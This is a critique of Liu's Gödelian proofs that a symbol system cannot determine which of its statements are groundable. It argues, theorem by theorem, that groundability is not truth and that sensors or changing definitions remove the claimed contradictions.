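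The first theorem concerns a system in which G is empty, like Harnad's learner with only a dictionary. By Liu's definition, none of the system's statements are groundable, so a program that answered "no" for every statement would always be right. Liu nevertheless argues that the system can't consistently and completely determine which of its statements are groundable, though his appendix states that an algorithm can decide groundability. His Gödelian argument adds nothing to the conclusion that nothing in the system is grounded, which follows immediately from the definition.

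The second theorem matters most because the later proofs build on it. Liu considers a system with a finite set of grounded symbols and constructs a sentence P equivalent to "P is not groundable". If P is groundable, then what it states is false, and the system proves that P is false. Liu says this contradicts the system's consistency and concludes that P is ungroundable and true.

There is no contradiction, because a system is inconsistent if it proves both a statement and its negation, and here it has proved only the negation. Liu's step would work if every groundable statement were true, but being groundable only means having a connection to G. "Horses have wings" consists of grounded words and is false, and P could be false in the same way. The sentence "This sentence contains no English words" also describes itself, and it is false. Gödel's argument avoids this problem because it concerns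 provability, and a system that proved both a sentence and its negation would be inconsistent.

The third proof has a similar fault. Liu supposes that the system has a rule for connecting any ungrounded sentence to a grounded symbol. Applying the rule to P makes P groundable, and therefore false, although the system had proved it. But applying the rule changes the definitions, so P can be true before and false afterward without contradiction, just as "This word is not in the dictionary" becomes false when an editor adds the word. Liu also argues, reasonably, that a system can't deduce a symbol for an experience it has never had, but a camera can supply the experience without any deduction.

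The fourth proof extends the second to a system with a separate algorithm that decides when to ground new symbols, so it fails if the second does. It also assumes that the algorithm's only input is the state of the first system, which rules out sensors. A thermostat applies one fixed rule, but its state still follows the temperature because it keeps receiving new readings.
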